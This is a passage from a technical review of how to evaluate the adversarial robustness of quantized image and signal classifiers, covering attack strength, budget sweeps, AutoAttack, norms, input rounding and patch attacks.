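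| Network | Clean accuracy | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The direct attack reproduced the original finding, with the tanh network 20 points ahead of full precision. But the tanh network was more accurate under the direct attack than under the transferred one, which is a sign of gradient masking, and on transferred images it fell 4 points behind full precision. The ReLU6 network, with the same number of bits, showed no such sign because the direct attack damaged it more than the transferred one. It trailed full precision under both attacks, by about 2 and 6 points. Lin and colleagues concluded that the apparent gain came mainly from tanh. They had no full-precision tanh network, so they could not separate the effect of tanh alone from the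 effect of combining it with rounding.

### Four to eight bits and vision transformers

Gupta and Ajanthan expected their method to work on networks with more than one bit but tested only binary ones. More recent evidence suggests that the gradients need little repair at eight bits. In Rehman and Shafique's 2026 tests on EEG recordings, attacking the 8-bit networks with images transferred from the full-precision network left accuracy only about 0.2 points higher than direct PGD did, with both PTQ and QAT. The gradients of the QAT and full-precision networks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. In pilot tests, PGD reached the same accuracy with 10, 20 and 50 steps. These were small four-class networks with a clean accuracy of about 57%, so they may have been less prone to extreme confidence than a classifier that is nearly always right.

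The evidence is less clear for two- and four-bit models. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that they were more accurate than 32-bit models under attacks with small perturbation budgets, but that their accuracy fell faster as the budget grew. It attributes the weaker attacks to distorted gradients and numerical instability. If that is right, at least part of the advantage comes from the attack failing. Adversarial patches, which heavily change one region of an image, remained effective when transferred from a 32-bit model to eight-, four- and two-bit models.

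There appear to be no published tests of rescaled attacks on quantized vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) examined four vision transformers after PTQ but did not attack them. Their accuracy was fairly stable at eight and six bits but fell by about 12 to 17 points at four bits. The cross-entropy loss on ordinary images also rose sharply in two of them. Rounding had therefore changed the probabilities that determine the error signal, so a β chosen for the full-precision transformer may not suit its 4-bit version.

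## Setting the strength of the attack

An attack with a usable gradient can still be too weak to show how robust a model is. FGSM takes one step, so it works best when the loss rises almost linearly from the original image to the altered one. A quantized model and its full-precision control can differ in how linear this rise is. Which model does better can also change with the perturbation budget ε. One FGSM run at one ε is therefore not enough to rank two models, although some of the main evidence that quantization weakens networks comes from such runs.

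### A gap measured with one step

Lin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at several activation bit-widths. They capped the activations with ReLU6, computed gradients with the STE, and ran FGSM at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Activation bits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (full precision) | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
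| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% |

The 5-bit network had almost the same clean accuracy as the full-precision one but was 9 points less accurate under attack. The 4-bit network was 20 points less accurate. Quantizing VGG-16, another image classifier, to five bits lowered its accuracy under attack by 25 points. Lin and colleagues also tested the Wide ResNets on adversarial images crafted on a separately trained VGG-16, and quantization again lowered accuracy. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the drops, since it would have made the quantized networks look more robust under the direct attack.

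### Error amplification

The result surprised Lin and colleagues, because rounding the pixels of an input image can remove small perturbations. To see what rounding does inside a network, they attacked 128 test images at budgets from 1 to 8 and recorded the activations after the Wide ResNet's first layer. With A for the clean activations and A′ for the attacked ones, they measured

D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

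before and after rounding the activations to three bits. Rounding reduced D at small budgets but increased it above ε = 3. In a quantized VGG-16, D also grew from layer to layer, and it grew more with fewer bits. Lin and colleagues concluded that a perturbation too small to matter in the image grows on its way through the network until it pushes activations across rounding thresholds, and rounding then enlarges it further. They call this error amplification.

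The turning point at ε = 3 probably depends on the network, because rounding can enlarge small changes too. Suppose an activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between two thresholds, and the attack changes it by d, which is less than the quantizer's step s. The activation crosses a threshold with probability d/s, and crossing changes its rounded value by s. The mean squared change after rounding is (d/s) · s² = s·d, which is larger than the original d². For ReLU6 at three bits, s is about 0.86, so when d = 0.1, rounding raises the mean squared change from 0.01 to 0.086. The reduction that Lin and colleagues saw probably came from activations that clustered away from the thresholds, such as values near zero. D also measures only how far activations move, and a larger movement may not change the predicted class.

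### A defence that limits amplification

Lin and colleagues' defence, Defensive Quantization, controls the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a chain of layers, it is at most the product of the layers' own constants. If each of 28 layers stretched distances by up to 1.2, the chain could stretch them by up to 1.2²⁸, or about 165. For a linear layer with weights W, the constant under the L2 norm is the largest singular value of W. Computing singular values throughout training would be too slow, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

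(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the sum runs over the layers, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero when every singular value of every W is 1.

With β = 0.001, accuracy under FGSM rose from 19.0% to 49.8% for the 4-bit Wide ResNet and from 39.3% to 49.1% for the full-precision one. The penalty removed the gap between them, but the defended networks did much worse under PGD. The table gives accuracy at ε = 2, 8 and 16. Its defended networks have 1-bit activations and β = 0.002.

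| CIFAR-10 network | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 59 / 39 / 29% | 56 / 1 / 0% |
| Defended | 68 / 53 / 42% | 62 / 4 / 0% |
| Full precision, adversarially trained | 74 / 46 / 31% | 76 / 44 / 20% |
| Defended, adversarially trained | 79 / 53 / 36% | 81 / 50 / 22% |

At ε = 8, the defence alone leaves 53% accuracy under FGSM but 4% under PGD. Added to adversarial training, it raises accuracy under PGD by 6 points. The penalty and the rounding may each account for some of that gain, but Lin and colleagues did not test this by running PGD on a full-precision network with the penalty. On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, the defence lowered accuracy on transferred PGD images at ε = 8 from 64% to 50%, although they write that it consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks.

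### Two explanations for the FGSM gap

The full-precision network's accuracy falls from 39% under FGSM to 1% under PGD, which casts doubt on the original comparison. Within the same budget, PGD fooled the network on nearly all the images where FGSM had failed. If the 4-bit network also falls to about zero under PGD, the two networks are equally easy to fool at ε = 8, and the 20-point FGSM gap measures only how well one step works on each. The 4-bit network may instead fail at smaller perturbations than the full-precision one, in which case the FGSM gap reflects a real difference in robustness. Lin and colleagues report no PGD results for their undefended 4- and 5-bit networks. In their later test with adversarially trained networks, a 2-bit ReLU6 model trailed full precision by only about 2 points under PGD.

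A method from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, can help to tell these explanations apart. For each image, let M be the margin, the correct class's logit minus that of its closest rival. Let L be the largest drop in M that the slope at the clean image predicts within the budget, D₁ the actual drop after one step, and D_PGD the drop under PGD. Then define

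- λ = M / L, the size of the margin relative to the slope;
- κ = (L − D₁) / L, the shortfall of the single step;
- ρ = (D_PGD − D₁) / L, the extra drop that PGD achieves.

The margin after PGD is L · (λ + κ − 1 − ρ), and the attack fails if this is positive. For a single step ρ is zero, so an image can survive because λ is large or because κ is large. Here is an example of each:

| | Image A | Image B |
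|---|---|---|
| Clean margin, M | 3 | 3 |
| Predicted drop, L | 4 | 2 |
| Margin after one step | 1 | 1 |
| λ | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| κ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drop under PGD | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Margin after PGD | −0.5 | 0.9 |

The single-step attack failed on both images. It failed on image A only because the step produced half the predicted drop, and PGD then succeeded. Image B had a large margin relative to its slope, and both attacks failed on it.

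If the full-precision Wide ResNet does better under FGSM because of a larger κ, the gap is weak evidence about robustness. The most direct test would be to run PGD on both networks until its results stop changing, at several budgets below 8 where both still classify some images correctly. If the 4-bit network does worse at every budget, and transferred and gradient-free attacks show the same pattern, quantization probably did weaken it. If the two accuracy curves coincide or cross, the FGSM result was misleading.

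### How attack strength can reverse a result

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, varied the attack budget ε. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units to recognize handwritten digits or to separate two interleaved spirals of points on a plane, and rounded the weights to between 1 and 10 bits. Then they ran FGSM with ε from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.005.

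On both tasks, extra bits raised accuracy under weak attacks and lowered it under strong ones. The number of bits made almost no difference at one ε in between, which Gorsline and colleagues call the critical attack strength. The critical strength was 0.01 for the digits and about 0.125 for the spirals. An evaluator who tested the digit networks only at ε = 0.005 would therefore conclude that quantization harms robustness, but would reach the opposite conclusion by testing only at 0.05.

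Gorsline and colleagues explain the crossover by two opposing effects. Finer weights let a network draw tighter boundaries between classes, which helps when the classes lie close together. Coarser weights leave more distance between the typical input and the nearest boundary. In their geometric model, a network with q-bit weights divides an n-dimensional input space into equal cells whose width halves with every added bit. The average L2 distance from an input to a boundary is then roughly

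1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2)).

For one-bit weights and the 784 pixels of a digit image, this gives 0.000016, whereas FGSM at the critical strength moves the image by 0.28. Gorsline and colleagues treat the model as a worst case and report that real networks did much better. The model may explain why fewer bits could help, but it is far too pessimistic to predict how much.

They also used only FGSM, so the low-bit networks' advantage at large ε could again come from a poor step. FGSM did fail at large ε on the spiral data. As ε increased, accuracy fell to about 0% and then rose again, because the full-size step carried points across the other spiral and back into a region of their own class. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, since a larger budget includes every smaller change, so if measured accuracy rises, the attack is missing adversarial inputs.

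Xiao and colleagues rounded both weights and activations and tested on ImageNet with ε = 0.5/255, a sixteenth of Lin and colleagues' budget. Even with FGSM they got the opposite result, with most low-bit networks more robust than the full-precision network. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 at full precision and at two bits with two QAT methods, DoReFa and LSQ, the second of which learns the quantizer's step during training. The last column counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds, including AutoAttack and attacks in other norms.

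| ResNet-18 | FGSM | PGD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 26.36% | 13.96% | 1.30% |
| 2-bit, DoReFa | 37.66% | 26.61% | 5.55% |
| 2-bit, LSQ | 46.85% | 33.01% | 3.73% |

LSQ scores 9 points higher than DoReFa under FGSM but 2 points lower in the worst case, so which method looks better depends on the attack. Both score higher than full precision throughout, but by at most 4 points in the worst case. At Xiao and colleagues' medium and large budgets, almost every score was close to zero.

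### Sweeping the budget

A sweep starts at ε = 0, where accuracy should equal clean accuracy, and continues until accuracy under a strong attack stops falling, normally at zero. The useful values of ε can be very small for networks without adversarial training. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, tests ImageNet classifiers at ε = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the 0–255 scale.

An attack that reduces every model's accuracy to 0% can't show which models are more robust. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) compared face classifiers with various privacy defences. At the usual ε of 0.031, AutoAttack reduced nearly every classifier's accuracy to 0%, so they repeated the attack with smaller values of ε. The table shows the results for a ResNet-152 without a defence and with each of three defences.

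| Defence | ε = 0.00001 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.0025 | ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 89.9% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| BiDO | 92.3% | 84.7% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| MID | 92.8% | 77.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| TL-DMI | 86.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the smallest budget, the attack can barely change the images, so the scores mostly reflect clean accuracies, which ranged from 91.1% to 95.8%. At ε = 0.0005, the undefended network is 90 points ahead of the one with TL-DMI. Testing only the smallest or the largest budget would have missed almost all of this difference.

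The curve is informative where accuracy is falling from its ceiling to its floor, but one point in that range may not be enough to compare models. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained one clothing classifier on attacks at ε = 0.1 and another on attacks at ε = 0.2. Under PGD at ε = 0.1 they scored 73.0% and 75.3%, but at ε = 0.2 they scored 8.4% and 68.2%. Evaluators can also compare the ε at which each model's accuracy falls to half its clean value. If the curves cross, neither model is more robust overall, and the report should include the crossing point.

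### Running the attack until the result stops moving

At each budget, the evaluator also has to make the attack strong enough. In outline:

```
for each model:
    for each ε, from 0 upwards:
        for each loss and each step size:
            run PGD from several random starts
            double the iterations until accuracy stops falling
        count an image as broken if any run at this ε
            or a smaller one has broken it
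    stop when accuracy reaches the floor
```

Including the changes found at smaller budgets is legitimate, because they also lie within the larger one. It also prevents the curve from rising.

**Iterations.** Huang and colleagues attacked 42 pretrained image models with 10 and then 200 steps of PGD under an L2 budget. One vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correctly classified images after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2 points. The score after 10 steps did not predict which models would collapse (rank correlation −0.006), but the median ρ after 10 steps predicted it well (0.81). The longer attack took 41 GPU-hours instead of 2, so ρ could help an evaluator decide which models need it most. For some models, even 200 steps were too few. In one group of images with large κ and ρ, 500 steps caused errors on 28% of those still correctly classified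 after 200.

None of these models was quantized, and Huang and colleagues excluded images with a zero gradient, the kind that an evaluator of quantized networks would particularly want to examine. Their results still show that an attack can converge on one model and be far from converging on another. In the EEG study by Rehman and Shafique, by contrast, 10 steps were enough.

**Step size.** PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too short. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran 10 steps of PGD on a small network that detects network intrusions, and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30. The average was 76.1% under PGD with a step size of 0.01, 71.3% under FGSM, and 67.9% under PGD with a step size of 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can move an input value by at most 0.1, so at larger budgets PGD never reaches the edge of the allowed region. This is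 a simpler explanation for the weakness than the one they give, which is partly based on projection.

Lin and colleagues' PGD had a similar limitation at ε = 2, where their formula gives only two steps of size 1. Their adversarially trained full-precision network had 76% accuracy under PGD and 74% under FGSM. An attack that starts at a random point may need to move up to 2ε to cross the allowed region. *The Shape of Events* sets the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so the attack can move that far.

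Very large steps are also worth trying. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. The largest tended to work best on models with masked gradients, possibly because it carries the attack past the region where the gradient is misleading. The paper also found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, often at a poor value, so a flat loss curve at one step size is weak evidence that the attack has converged.

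Additional random starts can compensate for a simpler attack, but they require more computation. On one CIFAR-10 defence, a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations reduced accuracy to 52.81%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 52.84% with far less computation. The search should also include the rescaled cross-entropy and DLR losses from the previous section.

*The Shape of Events* uses identical attack settings for every model. This applies equal effort to each, but may leave the attack unfinished on some. It is better to try the same list of settings on each model, continuing until that model's score stops changing.

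### AutoAttack and what a quantizer does to it

AutoAttack automates much of this search at a given ε. It runs four attacks with fixed settings.

| Component | How it searches | What it adds | How a quantizer can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 iterations with an automatic step size | No step size to choose | Zero gradients from rounding or saturated logits |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | The same, aimed in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes | Insensitive to the scale of the logits | Zero gradients from rounding |
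| Targeted FAB | Looks for the nearest point at which the class changes | Minimizes distance instead of maximizing a loss | A linear approximation of the boundary that rounding makes useless |
| Square Attack | Changes random square patches, up to 5,000 queries | Needs no gradient | Too few queries, or changes that leave the scores the same |

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. On a quantized network, a small step may cross no rounding threshold and leave the loss unchanged. Auto-PGD would count that step as a failure, and enough failures would make it halve the step size, making later steps even less likely to cross a threshold. This problem is most likely in small networks quantized to very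 few bits, since in a large network almost any step will change some rounded activation.

AutoAttack has a good record on full-precision models. Across 49 deterministic models from published defences, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points. But its components can fail badly on their own. Compared with the best component on the same model, cross-entropy Auto-PGD gave a robust accuracy up to 89 points higher, Square Attack up to 70, FAB up to 59 and targeted DLR under 12.

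One of the 49 models resembles a quantized network in that its output can jump, because its activation function keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its accuracy on clean images was 79.28%. FAB did not lower this accuracy at all, the two versions of Auto-PGD lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%, but an attack designed for this model later reduced it to 0%. AutoAttack probably overestimates robustness when its gradient attacks do much worse than Square Attack.

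When AutoAttack uses the true derivative on a network that rounds all its activations, three of its four components get no useful gradient. The reported score is then essentially that of the fourth, Square Attack, which uses random search. Random search can work well on such models. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, whose output is also constant except at jumps. Averaged over the same budgets, its accuracy on phishing websites was 98.0% under an attack that estimates gradients from small input changes, and 36.2% under Square Attack. But on most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in AutoAttack's own evaluation, Square Attack left accuracy several points higher than the best gradient attack. The remedy is to give AutoAttack a version of the model with backward pass approximation at every quantizer, and to report each component's score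 separately.

Random quantizers also complicate the use of AutoAttack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that when AutoAttack detects a randomized model, it only prints an easily missed warning suggesting the use of its randomized version. That version contains only gradient attacks, which can fail when gradients are masked. Someone evaluating a network with stochastic rounding would therefore need to add a gradient-free attack that averages the model's scores over many runs.

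## Choosing the norm and respecting the input grid

A perturbation budget needs a norm and a unit, and rounding affects both. Image files store each colour value as a whole number of grey levels from 0 to 255, so images already lie on a grid before a network processes them. A quantized network may then round its inputs to a coarser grid. An attack that ignores the file's grid can produce images that ordinary files can't store, and one that ignores the network's grid can change pixels without changing anything the network computes.

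### How each norm spreads a change over the pixels

Suppose the loss is linear in three pixel values, with slopes of 6, 2 and 0.5 per grey level. The table shows the change, in grey levels, that raises the loss most under each norm.

| Slope | L∞ budget of 2 | L2 budget of 3.46 | L0 budget of one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3.28 | up to 255 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.27 | 0 |

The L∞ attack moves every value by the full budget, while the L2 attack moves each value in proportion to its slope. The L0 attack changes only the value that matters most, but can push it to the end of the scale. Rounding to whole grey levels doesn't affect the L∞ and L0 changes, but it turns the L2 changes into 3, 1 and 0.

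Losing one small change to rounding matters little here, but an L2 attack on a large image may consist mostly of such changes. An L2 budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale equals 127.5 grey levels. Spread evenly, that budget changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 levels, but each of the 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 colour photograph by only 0.25 levels, so rounding removes the whole perturbation from the photograph. Real L2 attacks spread the change less evenly, so part of it usually survives.

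### Fixed budgets and smallest distortions

Bernhard and colleagues tested low-bit networks with five attacks. Three had a fixed L∞ budget: FGSM, its iterated version BIM (the basic iterative method), and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. The other two, Carlini-Wagner and a gradient-free variant called ZOO, minimised L2 distortion without a fixed budget.

Accuracy under an attack with a distance budget is not comparable to accuracy under an attack without one, because the latter only measures how often the search failed. Suppose an attack without a budget finds errors at L2 distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 on four images and fails on a fifth. The network's accuracy under this attack is 20%, but its accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 40% at a budget of 1.0. An evaluator can compare the 60% and 40% with accuracy under PGD at the same L2 budgets, but not the 20%.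 Sen and colleagues' average over four attacks mixed the two kinds of accuracy.

Budgets in different norms also need separate columns. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74 on the 0–1 scale, while an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 127 levels. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so a quantized model can be more robust than its control in one norm and less robust in the other.

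### A worked example with a 4-bit input

A 4-bit input quantizer has 16 allowed values, spaced 17 grey levels apart from 0 to 255 (0, 17, 34 and so on). It rounds values in the range 9–25 to 17, and values in the range 26–42 to 34.

If an attack adds 8 levels to every pixel value, values from 9 to 17 stay in their group and values from 18 to 25 cross into the next. If the pixel values are spread evenly, about 47% of them (8 in 17) rise by 17 levels and the rest do not change. An attack that adds 1 level moves only the top value in each group, or about 6% of pixels, but those also rise by 17 levels.

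Rounding does not alter the average change, since 8/17 of 17 is 8. But it increases the L2 length by a factor of 1.5 for the shift of 8 and 4.1 for the shift of 1, because it enlarges the changes that it does not remove.

The next table compares three changes to a CIFAR-10 image with almost the same L2 length, about 111 grey levels.

| Change before rounding | L∞ | Values that change after 4-bit rounding | Size of each change |
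|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels on all 3,072 values | 2 | about 361 | 17 |
| 17 levels on 42 values | 17 | 42 | 17 |
| 111 levels on one value | 111 | 1 | 102 or 119 |

The larger changes survive almost intact, while the 2-level change disappears from 88% of the values. A change can also disappear completely. The background of a handwritten digit is usually exactly 0, and the lowest group runs from 0 to 8, so adding 8 levels to the background has no effect, but adding 9 raises all of it by 17. On such images, robust accuracy may barely change up to ε = 8 and then drop suddenly, which a sweep with widely spaced budgets could miss.

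A white-box attacker can take the groups into account. At ε = 8, a value of 20 can reach only the group above, a value of 12 only the group below, and a value of 17 neither. The attacker can therefore move about 47% of the values in the desired direction and should leave the others alone. At ε = 17, every value away from the ends of the scale can move either way.

The evaluator should measure the budget on the image before the input quantizer, because that is what the attacker controls. If the attack code measures it after the quantizer, ε = 8 allows no change, since the nearest other allowed value is 17 levels away, and the model would seem perfectly robust. Adding the perturbation after the quantizer is also a mistake, because it tests the network on inputs it can never receive.

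### The unit of ε

Pipelines also rescale pixels in different ways. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three conventions for ImageNet classifiers, with i as the grey level. For each convention, the table adds what ε = 0.03 means if an attack applies it after rescaling.

| Normalisation | ε = 0.03 in grey levels |
|---|---|
| i/255 − 0.5 | 7.65 |
| 2i/255 − 1 | 3.83 |
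| i − mean | 0.03 |

The same ε allows a 255 times larger change when pixel values range from 0 to 1 than when they range from 0 to 255. If a pipeline also divides each colour channel by a different standard deviation, a single ε applied after normalisation corresponds to a different number of grey levels in each channel. The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works directly on pixels.

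Some inputs lack a natural scale like grey levels. Rehman and Shafique attacked EEG recordings after standardising them, so their ε has no physical unit. Their budget of 0.005 can serve to compare their own networks, but converting it to microvolts would require the statistics they used to standardise each recording.

An integer model's input quantizer has its own scale. Suppose the software subtracts 0.5 from pixels on the 0–1 scale and divides by 0.25, so that inputs run from −2 to 2. An 8-bit quantizer with exactly that range has a step of one grey level. If calibration sets the range to −2.5 to 2.5, the step becomes 1.25 grey levels, and a shift of one grey level leaves the quantized value of about one pixel in five unchanged. A range of −1.5 to 1.5 would clip the darkest and brightest eighths of the scale, and small changes there would disappear.

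### Adversarial examples as valid digital images

Most attacks produce floating-point images, and saving them as ordinary files rounds every value to a whole grey level. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, says this rounding slightly reduces quality. When the loss matters, the paper uses a greedy search to repair the rounded image by changing one pixel value at a time. All the success rates it reports are for rounded images.

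Later users of such attacks were not always as careful. Bu and colleagues ran 20 published tools with their default settings and compared success before and after rounding. Fourteen lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. The table shows seven of the attacks.

| Attack | How it changes the image | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One large L∞ step | 98.61% | 98.58% |
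| BIM | L∞ steps of whole grey levels | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA | Large changes to a few values | 96% | 96% |
| L-BFGS | Small L2 change | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | L∞ steps of varying size, with estimated gradients | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | Small L2 change to the nearest class boundary | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Smallest L2 change | 100% | 10% |

The table can't be used to rank the attacks, because FGSM was tested on 10,000 handwritten digits and the other attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, with several different classifiers. But the results are consistent with an effect of the norm, since large changes to a few pixels survived and small changes to many pixels often did not.

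The norm only partly explains an attack's loss from rounding. An attack that minimises distortion stops just beyond the class boundary, where even a little rounding can push the image back. When Bu and colleagues ran BIM in another toolkit, which by default searches for the point between the clean and attacked images where the class changes, BIM's loss from rounding rose from 0% to 90%. Setting the Carlini-Wagner attack to produce more confident errors reduced its loss but made the change to the image more visible.

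FGSM's tiny loss came from its budget of ε = 0.3, which is 76.5 grey levels, because a saved image can only store whole levels. The loss disappeared with ε = 76/255. More generally, an L∞ budget for saved 8-bit images effectively rounds down to a whole number of grey levels. For example, a budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so it allows a change of at most 7.

A budget below one grey level therefore contains no valid 8-bit image except the original. This affects some comparisons in the previous section, such as Xiao and colleagues' finding that most low-bit networks were more robust than full precision at ε = 0.5/255. No attacker could deliver those perturbations in an 8-bit file. Such budgets can still show how two networks respond to small changes, and they are realistic when the attacker controls a floating-point input. Otherwise, the smallest useful L∞ budget is 1/255, and evaluators who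 need finer distinctions can use an L2 or L0 budget.

### When to round and what to recheck

Rounding the image permanently after every attack step can stop the attack. If the step size is 0.4 grey levels, rounding undoes each step before the next one begins. The attack can instead keep a floating-point image and give the model a rounded copy:

```
x = original image in whole grey levels
x′ = x + a random change within the budget
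repeat:
    v = round(x′)
    if the quantized model misclassifies v, stop and save v
    compute the gradient at v, using the STE for the rounding
    x′ = Π( x′ + α · sign(gradient) )
```

Small steps now accumulate in x′ until they change v. If the L∞ budget is a whole number of grey levels, v always stays within the budget. BIM avoids the problem more simply by taking steps of whole levels, but those steps may be too coarse when the budget is only one or two levels.

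FGSM's results suggest that rounding only at the end is adequate for large L∞ budgets. In every case, the evaluator should save the final image, reload it through the deployed preprocessing, and check its class and its distance from the original. Rounding can slightly lengthen an L2 perturbation, so one exactly at the budget may exceed it afterward. The file format needs to be lossless, such as PNG, because JPEG compression changes the pixels again. Some software converts to integers by dropping the fraction, which turns 107.99 into 107.

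Bu and colleagues also designed an attack that uses only whole grey levels. It tries random integer perturbations within an L∞ budget and ranks them by the model's class probabilities. It then picks random pixels, narrows their range of changes towards the values in the best-ranked perturbations, and samples again. The attack succeeded on close to 100% of images. It uses no gradients, so it could be useful for networks with rounded inputs, but Bu and colleagues tested it on ordinary full-precision classifiers.

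### Patch attacks on quantized networks

A patch attack replaces a small region of the image with an arbitrary, clearly visible pattern. The attacker is limited in the area the patch can cover, so the attack resembles an L0 attack whose changed pixels are all next to each other. A 6 by 6 patch covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image. Rounding the input hardly affects the pattern, since even a 4-bit quantizer moves each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels.

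In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) created patches on 32-bit networks and tested them on networks with two to eight bits, most of which were trained with QAT. Their methods included LAVAN, which optimises a patch over many images and positions, and GAP, which they used to push every image towards one chosen class. The table shows how often the patches succeeded.

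| Network and patch | 32-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, LAVAN | 87% | 84% | 81% | 77% | 74% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10, GAP | 84% | 57% | 65% | 54% | 48% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet, LAVAN | 98% | not given | 65% | 60% | 52% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, LAVAN | 89% | 60% | not given | 55% | 51% |

The patches remained effective at every bit-width. On the 2-bit ResNet-56, LAVAN succeeded 73% of the time, and moving the patch by 18 pixels in each direction or rotating it by 30 degrees lowered this only to 70%. A 12 by 12 patch succeeded 85% of the time.

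The exact figures are less certain than the general result. For VGG-19 and a 6 by 6 LAVAN patch, attack success fell from 89% at 32 bits to 77% at two bits in one set of results, but rose from 88% to 91% in another. The second set also has identical numbers for two different patch sizes. All of these were transfer attacks. A patch optimised directly on the quantized network could succeed more often, so the decline at low precision may reflect poorer transfer rather than greater robustness.

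### Copies or separately trained networks?

Guesmi and colleagues attribute the patches' success partly to the similarity between the gradients of the 32-bit and quantized networks. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For patches it was 0.28 at eight bits and 0.13 at five. For PGD on all pixels, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, it fell as low as 0.08 at two bits. They conclude that quantization disrupts the gradients of pixel attacks more than those of patches.

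Gradient similarity is reasonable to measure. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that attacks produced more similar perturbations on two models when the models' gradients were more similar. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) used the same measure to show that its substitute model had gradients close to those of 16 targets with different architectures and bit-widths.

But a similarity of 0.28 is surprisingly low for an 8-bit copy of a network. Rehman and Shafique's 8-bit networks, derived from the full-precision ones, had similarities of at least 0.996. Two networks trained separately can have very different gradients even at the same precision, so the low values may reflect separate training more than rounding. Guesmi and colleagues describe testing the same model at lower precision, but also write that they trained each model for 50 epochs, so it is unclear whether the quantized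 networks started from the full-precision weights.

Later measurements strengthen the suspicion. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026), in *TriQDef*, compared every pair of four networks.

| Pair | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| 32-bit and 5-bit | 0.05 |
| 32-bit and 4-bit | 0.06 |
| 32-bit and 2-bit | 0.05 |
| 5-bit and 4-bit | 0.25 |
| 5-bit and 2-bit | 0.10 |
| 4-bit and 2-bit | 0.13 |

All three quantized networks are equally far from the full-precision network and closer to each other. If rounding caused the differences, the 5-bit network should be closer to full precision than the 2-bit one is. In one layer, the edges in the feature maps overlapped by about 20% between the full-precision network and each quantized one, but by at least 98% among the quantized ones. The quantized networks may have shared something that the full-precision one did not, such as a starting point, clipped activations,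 or gradients computed with the STE.

The training method is uncertain even for some of the main results. The 2024 paper labels its ImageNet figures for ResNet-34 as QAT, but *TriQDef* reports identical figures as PTQ. The interpretation of the drop from 98% to 65% at five bits depends on which label is correct, because only a PTQ network is certain to be a copy of the original.

A comparison in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, a 2025 paper by the same team, suggests how much this matters for pixel attacks. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

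| ε | Full precision | PTQ | QAT | Full precision, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.28% | 71.77% | 74.92% | 78.25% |
| 0.015 | 8.02% | 15.53% | 58.63% | 75.30% |
| 0.03 | 3.21% | 8.32% | 52.64% | 74.53% |

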